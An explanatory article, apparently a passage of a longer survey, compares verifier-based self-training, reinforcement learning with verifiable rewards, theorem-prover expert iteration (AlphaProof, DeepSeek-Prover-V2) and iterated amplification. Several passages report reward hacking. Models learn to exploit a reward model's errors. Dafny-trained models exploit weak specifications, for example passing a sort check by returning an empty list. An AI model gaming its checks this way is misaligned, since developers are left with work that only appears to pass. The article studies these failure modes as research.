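- The E-step holds the model fixed and finds the best q. With a 0/1 reward R(s), the best q is proportional to R(s) · p(s | x), which is again the model's distribution conditioned on success.
- The M-step holds q fixed and adjusts the model to make solutions drawn from q as likely as possible. This is supervised fine-tuning on the solutions that passed.

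If both steps are exact, the sum of the log pass rates on the training problems never decreases from one round to the next. This argument requires the verifier because O is undefined without it.

In exact EM, every problem has the same total weight, however often the model solves it. In practice, filtering collects more examples from easier problems, so Singh and colleagues limit the number of examples per problem.

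The guarantee also covers only the training problems. Accuracy on these rose in every round, but accuracy on new problems didn't. On MATH, three rounds raised the largest PaLM 2 model's accuracy by 6.34 percentage points, to 41.9%. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so generating new samples each round helped a little. On the coding problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and performance then declined. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the smaller training set.

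They also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution from each source for each of about 5,000 MATH problems. The model's solutions worked better. They suggest that these were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model would naturally write. They left out rationalization because in early trials it substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but incorrect reasoning.

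### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The next change was to replace the filter with RLVR. Developers were already using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the first model's outputs. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a version that replaces the reward model with a checking function v. Training maximises the average value of

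v(x, s) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference copy. The second term discourages π from drifting far from the copy, and β sets how strongly.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied RLVR on a large scale. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as a pre-trained model and saw no worked examples. The prompt only told it to reason before answering. For each question it wrote 16 attempts, and simple rules rewarded a correct final answer (or a program that passed its tests) and the required layout. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each attempt i with the rest of its group:

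A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 16 attempts have the right layout and four reach the right answer, each success gets a score of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one reaches the right answer, its score is close to 4, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect. RLVR, like STaR, therefore gets no training signal from problems that the model never solves.

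Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a number, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. The rationales also grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives without being shown how.

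*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's pre-training data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the report, this material let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that, in large-scale training, models learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* names hard questions, enough computing power and "a reliable verifier" as the key ingredients, and acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a reliable verifier for tasks such as writing.

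DeepSeek used both kinds of training for the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. It started with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RLVR. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the resulting model then generated candidate solutions for a rejection-sampling stage, which together with other material yielded about 800,000 training examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked teaching the model to exploit them.

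### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

A filter and GRPO can use the same problems and the same verifier, but GRPO also learns from failures and takes new samples after every update. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the two on a four-billion-parameter model. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of whole numbers in several steps, then compute a count, sum or median. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings on each of three sets of training problems and kept the best. For GRPO, Chaudhry used a single standard recipe.

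GRPO still beat the filter by 8 to 11 percentage points on every set. In the main comparison it scored 77.8%, against 66.9% for the filter and 67.3% for the untrained model. Three rounds of filtering, with new samples each time, closed about 30% of the gap. Most of GRPO's advantage came on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of these and the filtered models did no better, while the GRPO models solved between 41% and 58%. Filtering left few solutions to hard problems to train on. When a third of the training problems were hard, they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that passed.

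Chaudhry also ran GRPO with two rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy fell to 47.7% when a coin flip decided the reward. It was 63.7% when any clearly stated answer earned the reward, compared with 78.7% when the reward was for correct answers. The algorithm, problems and amount of training were the same in all three runs, so the improvement came from the information in the answer key.

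The comparison covers one artificial task and one small model. Chaudhry also cites earlier studies in which filtered training on samples from the current model performed close to GRPO, so the size of the gap probably depends on how often a method takes new samples. Adding failed attempts to the supervised data can also narrow the gap. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines wrong attempts, prompts to reflect and a correct solution into one training example. This consistently beat ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics, especially on hard problems.

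However, reinforcement learning isn't always worth the extra effort. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model to diagnose faults in AI training runs. After training on 1,200 correct demonstrations, the model scored 0.785 on the hard problems. After fifteen steps of GRPO without demonstrations, it scored 0.314, almost the same as before training. That run was very short, but GRPO also added little when applied after training on the demonstrations. Most of the remaining mistakes were the same in every sample, so each group probably had too little variation for GRPO to learn much.

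### How developers use these methods in 2026

RLVR is now a standard stage in building reasoning models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an NVIDIA report, describes it as the primary stage of reinforcement learning, before separate stages for software engineering and human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers the company's next model, describes a single RLVR stage for mathematics, code, web search, office work, safety and chat, with 16 attempts per problem. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says RLVR is appealing because a program can check every training problem for that model unambiguously, so its developers did not have to train a reward model and cope with its errors.

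Developers also select problems to suit the method. *VeriEvol* (2026), which generates maths problems about images, estimates a model's pass rate on each problem before further reinforcement learning. It drops problems the model always solves and those it never solves, which may be too hard or have a wrong answer in the key.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also still used, sometimes as preparation for reinforcement learning. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on AI models that answer questions about the weather, uses it both on its own and as preparation. An attempt has to get full marks from the verifier and use the right tool. A four-billion-parameter model met both conditions in 31.7% of attempts, and a 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0%. At most two of these successful attempts per question go into the training data, with preference given to those with fewer errors and fewer turns.

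As training spreads to tasks that a program can't check, it increasingly combines verifiers with learned judges. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage that mixes RLVR with RLHF and sends each attempt to either a verifier or a reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek built its 2026 models by training more than ten specialist models with GRPO, then training a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the single model had written. Rules or tests score the easily checked tasks. For the others, the model in training also acts as the judge, scoring attempts against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring robust with very few human annotations. But a judge that shares its weights with the model it scores is not a verifier, and the rubrics and those few annotations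 are its only outside standards.

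## Expert iteration with formal theorem provers

An answer key doesn't help grade proofs, because the conclusion is known in advance and the reasoning is the whole answer. Formal mathematics has a stricter verifier, a program that checks every step. Since 2020, developers have used such programs to train language models with expert iteration, a loop that had already worked for board games.

### Formal statements, tactics and proof kernels

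A proof assistant is a programming language for mathematics, together with software that checks the proofs people write in it. Most of the systems below use one called Lean. A formal statement is a claim in such a language, precise enough for a program to work with. This two-line example is adapted from Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*:

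```
theorem flip_and : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h; simp [h]
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". The second line is the proof, which consists of two tactics, small programs that move a proof forward. During a proof, Lean tracks the remaining goals and the facts available for reaching them. `intro P Q h` gives the name h to the assumption that P and Q are both true, which leaves "Q and P" as the goal. Then `simp [h]` simplifies the goal using h, and nothing is left to prove.

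Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them for correctness. As they run, they build a proof term, a data structure that contains the entire argument from axioms to conclusion. The proof kernel, a small trusted program, accepts the term only if every step is valid. The term for this example is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel applies the same check whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the tactics.

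Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets people outline a proof first and fill in the gaps later.

### One round of the loop

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a prover built at OpenAI. Polu and Sutskever used an older language, Metamath, partly because a few hundred lines of code can check its proofs. Every step in Metamath applies an earlier theorem, with particular terms substituted for its variables. For example, to prove 3 + 2 = 5, a prover can apply the rule that two quantities are equal if both equal a third. The rule doesn't specify the third quantity, so the prover has to come up with one. Choosing 4 + 1 leaves two easier goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. Older automated provers were bad at inventing such terms, and Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model would do better.

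They first trained the model on about three million steps from human-written proofs. One round of their loop then works as follows:

1. The model reads a goal and proposes 32 tactics.
2. The checker tries each one. It rejects those that don't apply and returns the new goals that the others lead to.
3. A search program adds the new goals to a tree and picks the next one to work on. At first it picks the goal that the model reached through the most probable tactics. It works on up to 128 goals this way.
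4. If the tactics along some part of the tree leave no goals open, they form a complete proof.
5. The accepted proofs join the training data, and the developers retrain the model.

The search also produces data about which goals are worth pursuing. By the end, the checker has confirmed proofs of some goals in the tree but not of others. The model trains on these labels to estimate f(g), the probability that it can prove goal g. When a tactic produces several goals, the prover needs all of them, so the value of the step is the product

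V = f(g₁) × f(g₂) × …

A step that leaves two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 therefore has a value of 0.45. In later rounds, the search works on the most promising goals first. The positive labels are reliable because each one comes with a proof. A negative label only means that the search failed, so the goal may still be provable.

Two rounds raised the share of unseen theorems that the 774-million-parameter model could prove from 42.6% to 47.2%. Most of the improvement came from the value estimates, since adding new proofs to the training data without value estimates gave only 43.2%. With longer searches and more attempts, the final model proved 56.22% of the theorems in a held-out test set, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. GPT-f also found shorter proofs of known theorems, and the maintainers of the main Metamath library accepted 23 of these proofs.

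### Problems without proofs

GPT-f practised on theorems that already had human proofs. A loop that needs only the statements can use many more problems, but their difficulty then matters a great deal, because a prover learns nothing from statements that are too hard for it. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, whereas a theorem prover has no opponent. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that a large set of statements of varied difficulty could take the opponent's place. The model would prove the easy ones first, and training on those proofs would bring slightly harder ones within reach.

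They tested this in Lean on 5,600 program-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. The model saw proofs of only 100 other, easy inequalities. When it searched for proofs repeatedly without retraining, it never proved an inequality at the hardest level. When they retrained it on its own proofs between searches, it proved six of the 800 at that level. Six is not many, but the result shows that training on its own accepted proofs let the model solve problems that repeated searching had not.

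The full curriculum combined these inequalities with about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library and 327 exercises, mostly from textbooks, translated into Lean by hand. The search again worked on the most promising goals first, but its value estimate now predicted how many steps remained, so it favoured short proofs. After each of eight rounds, the developers pooled all the proofs found so far, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the original model again. When they ran the loop on the library theorems alone, the model had generated more than 90% of the training data by the end, and the average length of the proofs it found had fallen from 4.8 steps to 4.0.

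The standard test was miniF2F, whose test set contains 244 formal statements of problems from school competitions and similar sources. With 64 attempts per problem, the final model proved 36.6% of them, a modest improvement on the 33.6% it proved before the eight rounds. It proved only 100 of the 327 exercises, which suggests there were too few easy steps between the hard ones. Polu and colleagues thought the main weakness was that the model could rarely combine more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. They suggested that automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean could supply many more problems.

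### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's prover, AlphaProof, applies expert iteration on a very large scale by adapting the AlphaGo Zero method to Lean. A network with three billion parameters takes the current goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search explores where those tactics lead. When several tactics could work, only one has to succeed, but when a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search has to prove every part. It prioritizes the part that seems hardest, because work on the others would be wasted if that part were impossible to prove.

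The reward is −1 for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward its value. If one part takes three tactics and another takes seven, the value is −7, not −10. The developers chose this rule because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

To create training problems, Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about one million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal ones, with several attempts at each translation. A scheduling program chooses a statement and assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, with equal probability. It prioritizes new problems and those AlphaProof has recently solved in some attempts but not others. After each failure on a problem, it increases the length of the next search by 17%, up to a limit.

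Hubert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the network learns in much the same way as in the earlier loops. Training leaves out failed attempts and teaches the network to reproduce the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs and to predict how many steps remained at each point. A tenth of the examples still come from human proofs. As training went on, the network took over some of what the search had been doing. The final version could solve about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more.

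AlphaProof can also run the whole loop again for a single hard problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then trains on those variants until it can prove the original. The table gives its scores on three tests and the average time per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and computing time | miniF2F test set | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam test set |
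|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad set contains 258 non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The Putnam is an American contest for undergraduates. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

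At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It took two to three days on each problem it solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so another language model suggested 500 possible answers to each. For two of these problems, AlphaProof quickly disproved 98% or more of the wrong suggestions, but for the hardest it disproved only 7%.

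AlphaProof's proofs don't always look like human ones, because a single tactic can carry out many inferences. For one inequality from the 2020 IMO, Hubert and colleagues show a proof with only two main steps. The first applies a standard theorem about averages, and the second calls a general-purpose tactic for algebra.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and proof by lemmas

AlphaProof splits a goal whenever a tactic happens to divide it. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, made splitting a deliberate first step. Their method uses two models, a large general-purpose one called DeepSeek-V3 and a much smaller prover with seven billion parameters. It proceeds as follows:

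1. DeepSeek-V3 reads a formal theorem and plans a proof in ordinary language.
2. It turns the plan into a Lean outline. Each intermediate claim, or lemma, is a line such as `have h₃ : q ≥ 3 := by sorry`, which states the claim and leaves its proof blank.
3. A program turns each lemma into a separate theorem, with the lemmas before it as extra assumptions.
4. The small prover tries to prove each of these theorems, and Lean checks its attempts.
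5. If every lemma has a proof, the program puts the proofs into the outline in place of the blanks. The result is a complete proof of the original theorem, which Lean can check like any other.

Dividing the work this way saves computing time because most attempts use the small model. It also suits DeepSeek-V3, because general-purpose models of the time could plan a proof and state its lemmas in Lean but struggled to write complete Lean proofs.

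Some of the lemmas then become practice problems, both with the earlier lemmas as assumptions and without them. The small prover trains on these and its other problems by expert iteration. In each round, the current best model attempts the problems that no earlier round has solved, and the proofs that Lean accepts are added to the training data.

The other purpose is to teach a single model both to plan a proof and to write it. Ren and colleagues selected theorems that the small prover couldn't prove directly but for which it had proved every lemma. They joined DeepSeek-V3's plan for each theorem to the assembled proof, which gave them a few hundred examples of a plan followed by a matching proof. They fine-tuned a model with 671 billion parameters on these examples and on the proofs from expert iteration. They then trained it with GRPO, using 32 attempts at each theorem and a reward of 1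 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't. The structure of the model's proofs often differed from its plans, so early in this training they added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas. This improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

The finished model writes whole proofs, with no tree search. It proved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. Planning accounts for some of this performance, since the same model scored 73.8% with 32 attempts when it wrote Lean code without planning first. It did much worse on undergraduate mathematics, where it solved 49 of 658 Putnam problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each.

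One of the printed examples is a 1992 IMO problem, which is to find all whole numbers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The model's outline has four lemmas. The first three are that p is at least 2, q at least 3 and r at least 4. The fourth is the theorem itself, so the decomposition leaves nearly all the work in the proof of that lemma. The written plan also contains an algebra mistake that the model never corrects. In one case, the plan gives −47 as the required value of a product, when the right value is 20. Either value rules that case out, so the conclusion still holds, and the mistake can't affect the validity of the proof because Lean doesn't check the plan.

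Of all the verifier-based loops, this one looks most like amplification. One model splits a hard question, copies of a second model answer the parts, a program combines the results, and a new model learns to produce the combined answer by itself. Whether that makes it a form of IDA depends on where the training signal comes from. In the 2018 experiment on iterated amplification, a wrong answer to a subquestion could pass into the training target. Here, a false lemma has no proof, so the small prover can't complete the outline. If the lemmas are true but don't lead to the theorem, the final step fails. A bad split therefore wastes computing time, but it can't put an invalid proof into the training data.

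### Step-by-step rewards and the provers of 2026

A single reward for the whole proof ignores much of what Lean reports. When a proof fails, Lean also identifies which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used this information for training. Suppose that a proof has five tactics and the third contains the first error. The first two tactics get one score, and the last three get a lower one, because everything after an error builds on an invalid step. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. The training signal for tactic j in attempt i is

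A(i, j) = score(i, j) − the share of attempts in the group that succeeded

The subtraction makes the penalty for an error larger on easy problems, where most attempts succeed. Kim and Yun add this signal to GRPO's usual one, but only at the first fragment of text in each tactic.

Training this way raised one seven-billion-parameter prover's miniF2F score from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts. Its score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, stayed at about 19%. These figures compare the prover before and after the extra training, so they don't separate the effect of step-by-step rewards from the effect of more practice. However, Kim and Yun report that step-by-step rewards beat whole-proof rewards in most of their settings. The small gains make sense because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, and a prover can make any number of valid steps without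 getting closer to the theorem.

The best provers have improved much more than this. Tan's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026), reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solves nearly 88% of the Putnam problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved about 7% the year before. Tan also reports that Harmonic's system Aristotle has stated and proved in Lean several problems posed by Paul Erdős that had been open for decades, including number 728. Such problems have no answer key or human proof to copy, but the kernel can check a proof of one as easily as it checks a proof of a homework exercise.

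Splitting a problem also helps without any training. Tan built a system around a fixed model that divides a task into parts, reads Lean's error messages and revises its attempts. On a small set of tasks that involve writing a program and proving it correct, the system's success rate was 69.2%, compared with 46.2% when the model just repaired its own mistakes. The system has several components, so dividing the task accounts for only some of the improvement.

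### What the kernel guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, as long as the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are sound. This guarantee is far stronger than the one an answer key provides, but developers still have to make sure that nothing bypasses it. DeepMind rechecks each of AlphaProof's finished proofs with the standard version of Lean. It also confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, since a proof that could add its own axioms could prove anything.

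The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Small differences in convention can cause errors. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a translator who writes "a − b + b = a" for natural numbers has written a false statement. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 5. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case every conclusion follows from them and a prover can "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

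The standard tests have had errors like these. Hubert and colleagues found miniF2F problems that were false as stated and others with contradictory assumptions, so they used a corrected version, which makes AlphaProof's score hard to compare with earlier ones. They also found mistranslated Putnam problems. Polu and colleagues note that the formal version of one of the two IMO problems their model solved was much weaker than the original.

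Careful translation is slow even for experts. According to Tan, a team of mathematicians spent a month putting just the statement of one theorem into Lean for a well-known project in advanced mathematics. At the 2024 IMO, specialists translated the problems for AlphaProof by hand and had still not translated one combinatorics problem by the end of the first day. DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve, but on a sample of 50 earlier IMO problems it was right only 60% of the time, and only a third of the time in combinatorics.

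AlphaProof could train on millions of translations from such an unreliable source because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement to try to prove or disprove, and a valid proof of it is a good example of reasoning. The error matters when someone wants to know whether the original claim is true, or when the formal statement is supposed to describe useful work.

Tan encountered the second case when training models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal specification. In the first experiments, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were partly exploiting weak specifications. For example, a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order would accept a program that always returns an empty list. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work over several turns, the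 share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

DeepMind used the kernel to improve translation itself. Its translator produced many formal versions of problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove each version equivalent to the expert's. The versions it proved equivalent became new training data, much as correct answers do in STaR. The process started with about 7,000 examples and produced about 70,000. But it works only for problems that have an expert translation, which requires a person to read the original problem and decide what it means.

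## What separates the two training signals

Iterated amplification has no equivalent of the proof kernel or the answer key. Christiano and colleagues write that a human must take part because there is "no external objective to guide learning", and they call this the key difference between their method and expert iteration.

Verifier-filtered self-training and iterated amplification differ in where their targets or rewards come from. Either method can use imitation or reinforcement learning. STaR and AlphaProof learn largely by imitating selected outputs. The 2018 version of IDA also trained X by imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it.

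### Four differences

In verifier-filtered self-training, the definition of a good answer is set before training starts, and nothing the model learns can change it. In iterated amplification, how the overseer splits questions and combines replies determines what counts as a good answer.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction among methods that need no human labels. It calls a reward intrinsic if it comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities, and external if it comes from something like a compiler, a proof assistant or a large body of existing text. It argues that external rewards stay reliable as the model improves, since a compiler doesn't get worse at checking programs as they become more sophisticated. IDA fits neither category, because its standard comes from a person who applies it to material that copies of the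 model supply.

New information also enters the two loops at different points. A verifier's verdict tells the training process something that the model didn't decide. If the model's pass rate on a problem is p, one verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass/fail verdict carries 1 bit of information when the model's pass rate p is 50%, 0.29 bits when it is 5% and none when it is zero, so the model can't learn from filtered self-training on a problem it always fails. In iterated amplification (IDA), new information comes from the overseer, who decides what to ask and how to combine the replies, and from any facts the overseer can look up. The sub-answers contain only what the model X already knew, but combining them can produce an answer that X couldn't have given, as when the person in Christiano's example compared the solubility of salt and sugar.

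The two loops also correct errors differently. A verifier tests each answer independently, so it applies the same test to a mistake in the ninth round as to one in the first. In IDA, only the overseer checks the answers, and it misses mistakes that are consistent with each other. However, reliable answers to the easiest questions can gradually improve the answers that depend on them.

The two methods suit different tasks. Verifier-filtered self-training needs a verifier that uses little enough compute to run on thousands of attempts, and a model that passes it at least occasionally. IDA needs a task that the overseer can keep splitting until the pieces are small enough to answer. Some tasks meet only one of these requirements. A proof that depends on one unexpected idea may be easy to check but very hard to split up in advance, while a transit plan may split up well even though no program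 can grade it.

### The same problem, trained both ways

Both methods can be applied to the permutation task from the 2018 experiment, so it shows how the difference between their training signals affects errors. In this example, the model must find where an element ends up after applying the rule σ 32 times. The percentages below are illustrative, not measured.

Under IDA, the overseer builds the answer from two 16-step answers, which X learned to give from pairs of 8-step answers, and so on down to 2-step answers, whose targets come from guaranteed lookups. Suppose that X has learned the 2-step questions, the squares of σ, with a 1% error rate. An answer at the next level is right only if both of the answers below it are right, so if a is the share of right answers at one level, the share at the next is a². Four doublings lead from 2 steps to 32:

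0.99^(2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

The error rate has grown from 1% to about 15%. This assumes that errors are independent, that the overseer neither makes nor catches any, and that X copies its targets exactly, including their errors. It also ignores the rare case in which two wrong sub-answers lead to the right element. The last column of the table drops the assumption of exact copying and assumes instead that X adds a further 1% of errors each time it learns a new level.

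| Steps | Error rate if X copies its targets exactly | Error rate if X adds 1% at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| 32 | 14.9% | 26.8% |

The actual errors could also be smaller than this. The targets for 2-step questions are always right, so further training can keep reducing the error on those questions. If it falls to 0.1%, the error at 32 steps falls to 1.6%. A model may also smooth out scattered mistakes in its targets, because only the right answers follow a pattern. Both effects may help explain why the losses stayed small in the 2018 experiment.

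The overseer could also ask every subquestion three times and take the majority answer. If errors were independent, this would cut a 1% error rate to 0.03%. But copies of one trained model will often make the same mistake on the same question, and then asking again doesn't help.

Now suppose a developer trains X on the same question with a verifier. X guesses the final position directly, and a program applies σ 32 times and compares the result with X's guess. If X is right 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 right answers, and a perfect verifier keeps only those. The developer needs twenty attempts on average for each training example, but no wrong answers enter the training data.

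An imperfect verifier is another matter. Let f be the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and assume that it accepts every right one. Then the share of right answers among those it keeps is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With f at 1%, the verifier accepts 9.5 of the 950 wrong answers, and 84% of the answers it keeps are right. If X is right only 0.5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 5 right answers and 995 wrong ones. About 10 of the wrong ones get through, so only 33% of the kept answers are right. The verifier is as accurate as before, but there are far more wrong answers for each right one. A verifier that seems good enough on easy problems can therefore produce mostly wrong training data on hard ones.

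The effect of later rounds depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. Suppose X learns to reproduce the kept answers in the same proportions. If the verifier's mistakes are random, a second round of filtering raises the share of right answers from 33% to 98%, because most wrong answers that passed the first round fail the second. If the verifier accepts certain wrong answers every time, the share stays at 33% however often the filter runs.

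This comparison makes the verifier look more useful than it is, because the program has to work out the answer to this question itself before it can check one. A developer who has the program could therefore train X on correct answers directly. Formal proofs are a better case for filtering, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

### A finished game

Readers raised the problem of uncorrected errors in the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. One argued that AlphaGo Zero's search works partly because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network's move predictions from drifting away from actual game results. Christiano called AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" in his reply to this comment.

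The commenter later withdrew part of the argument. They had pictured a model searching through predictions of its own behaviour for one that would stay the same when repeated. When they realised that the "tree" in IDA was a tree of subtasks, they found the analogy with Go much closer. But the point about grounding didn't depend on this misunderstanding. Someone asked whether IDA's model is grounded too, because the consultations eventually reach a person who has no model left to consult. The reply was that this is true when collecting training data, but a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random. That result gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that IDA's model doesn't get.

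The two chains end in sources that differ in reliability. The rules of Go identify the winner correctly however badly the players play. A person at the bottom of an IDA tree can answer only as well as their knowledge allows, and their answer can help with the original question only if everyone above them asked the right questions and combined the replies sensibly. The guaranteed lookups in the permutation task are as reliable as the rules of Go, but a transit planner has no comparable source of answers.

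### When the model votes on the answer

Several methods developed since 2022 work without ground truth, but that is not enough to make them IDA. The simplest uses a vote. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 rationales for each question from a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used the most common final answer as the label, although it is "not necessarily a correct answer", and fine-tuned the model on every rationale that reached it. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, then tips 20%. Two rationales arrive at $108. A third leaves out the appetizer and arrives at $96. The program discards it because its answer is not the most common one.

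Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, both measured with voting at test time. The labels were good enough because large majorities were usually right. Wrong majorities tended to be smaller, so they contributed fewer rationales to the training data.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used the vote as a reward to train a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model makes 64 attempts at a question, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 12.9% to 40.2%.

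The result is surprising because the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still right. Suppose the true answer is 7, and ten attempts give the answer 4 three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The label, 4, is wrong, but seven of the ten attempts still correctly get a reward of 0. This explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because whenever the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and any right answer gets 0.

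The loop did more than copy its first set of labels, though. After training, the model's single attempts were more accurate than the original model's majority votes, because the votes improved along with the model. The gains were largest where the model already had some ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on five levels of difficulty, its accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

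Voting also compares reasonably well with an answer key over short runs. *Better, Faster* (2026) tested one self-training method with majority-vote labels and with known answers. The majority-vote labels gave slightly worse results but still produced an average gain of 6.14%.

What voting can't do is correct a mistake that the model makes more often than not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one attempt is right, and let V be the probability that a vote among m attempts disagrees with the answer that the model gives most often overall. More attempts make V shrink rapidly:

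V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If the model's usual answer is right, the label is wrong with probability V. If the usual answer is wrong, the label is wrong with probability 1 − V, which rises with extra attempts. A model that is right 40% of the time has a 35% chance of producing a right majority with three attempts, but only about a 2% chance with 101. Wang and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to tell which questions have a wrong majority without outside supervision.

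Training on the vote then strengthens whichever answer was ahead. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. He and colleagues show that if training fully optimised the reward for one round, the share would become

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. This is the formula for the imperfect verifier again, with f equal to e^(−1/β), except that p now measures popularity where it used to measure correctness. A real update moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge on a model that always gives its initial majority answer. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update increases its share.

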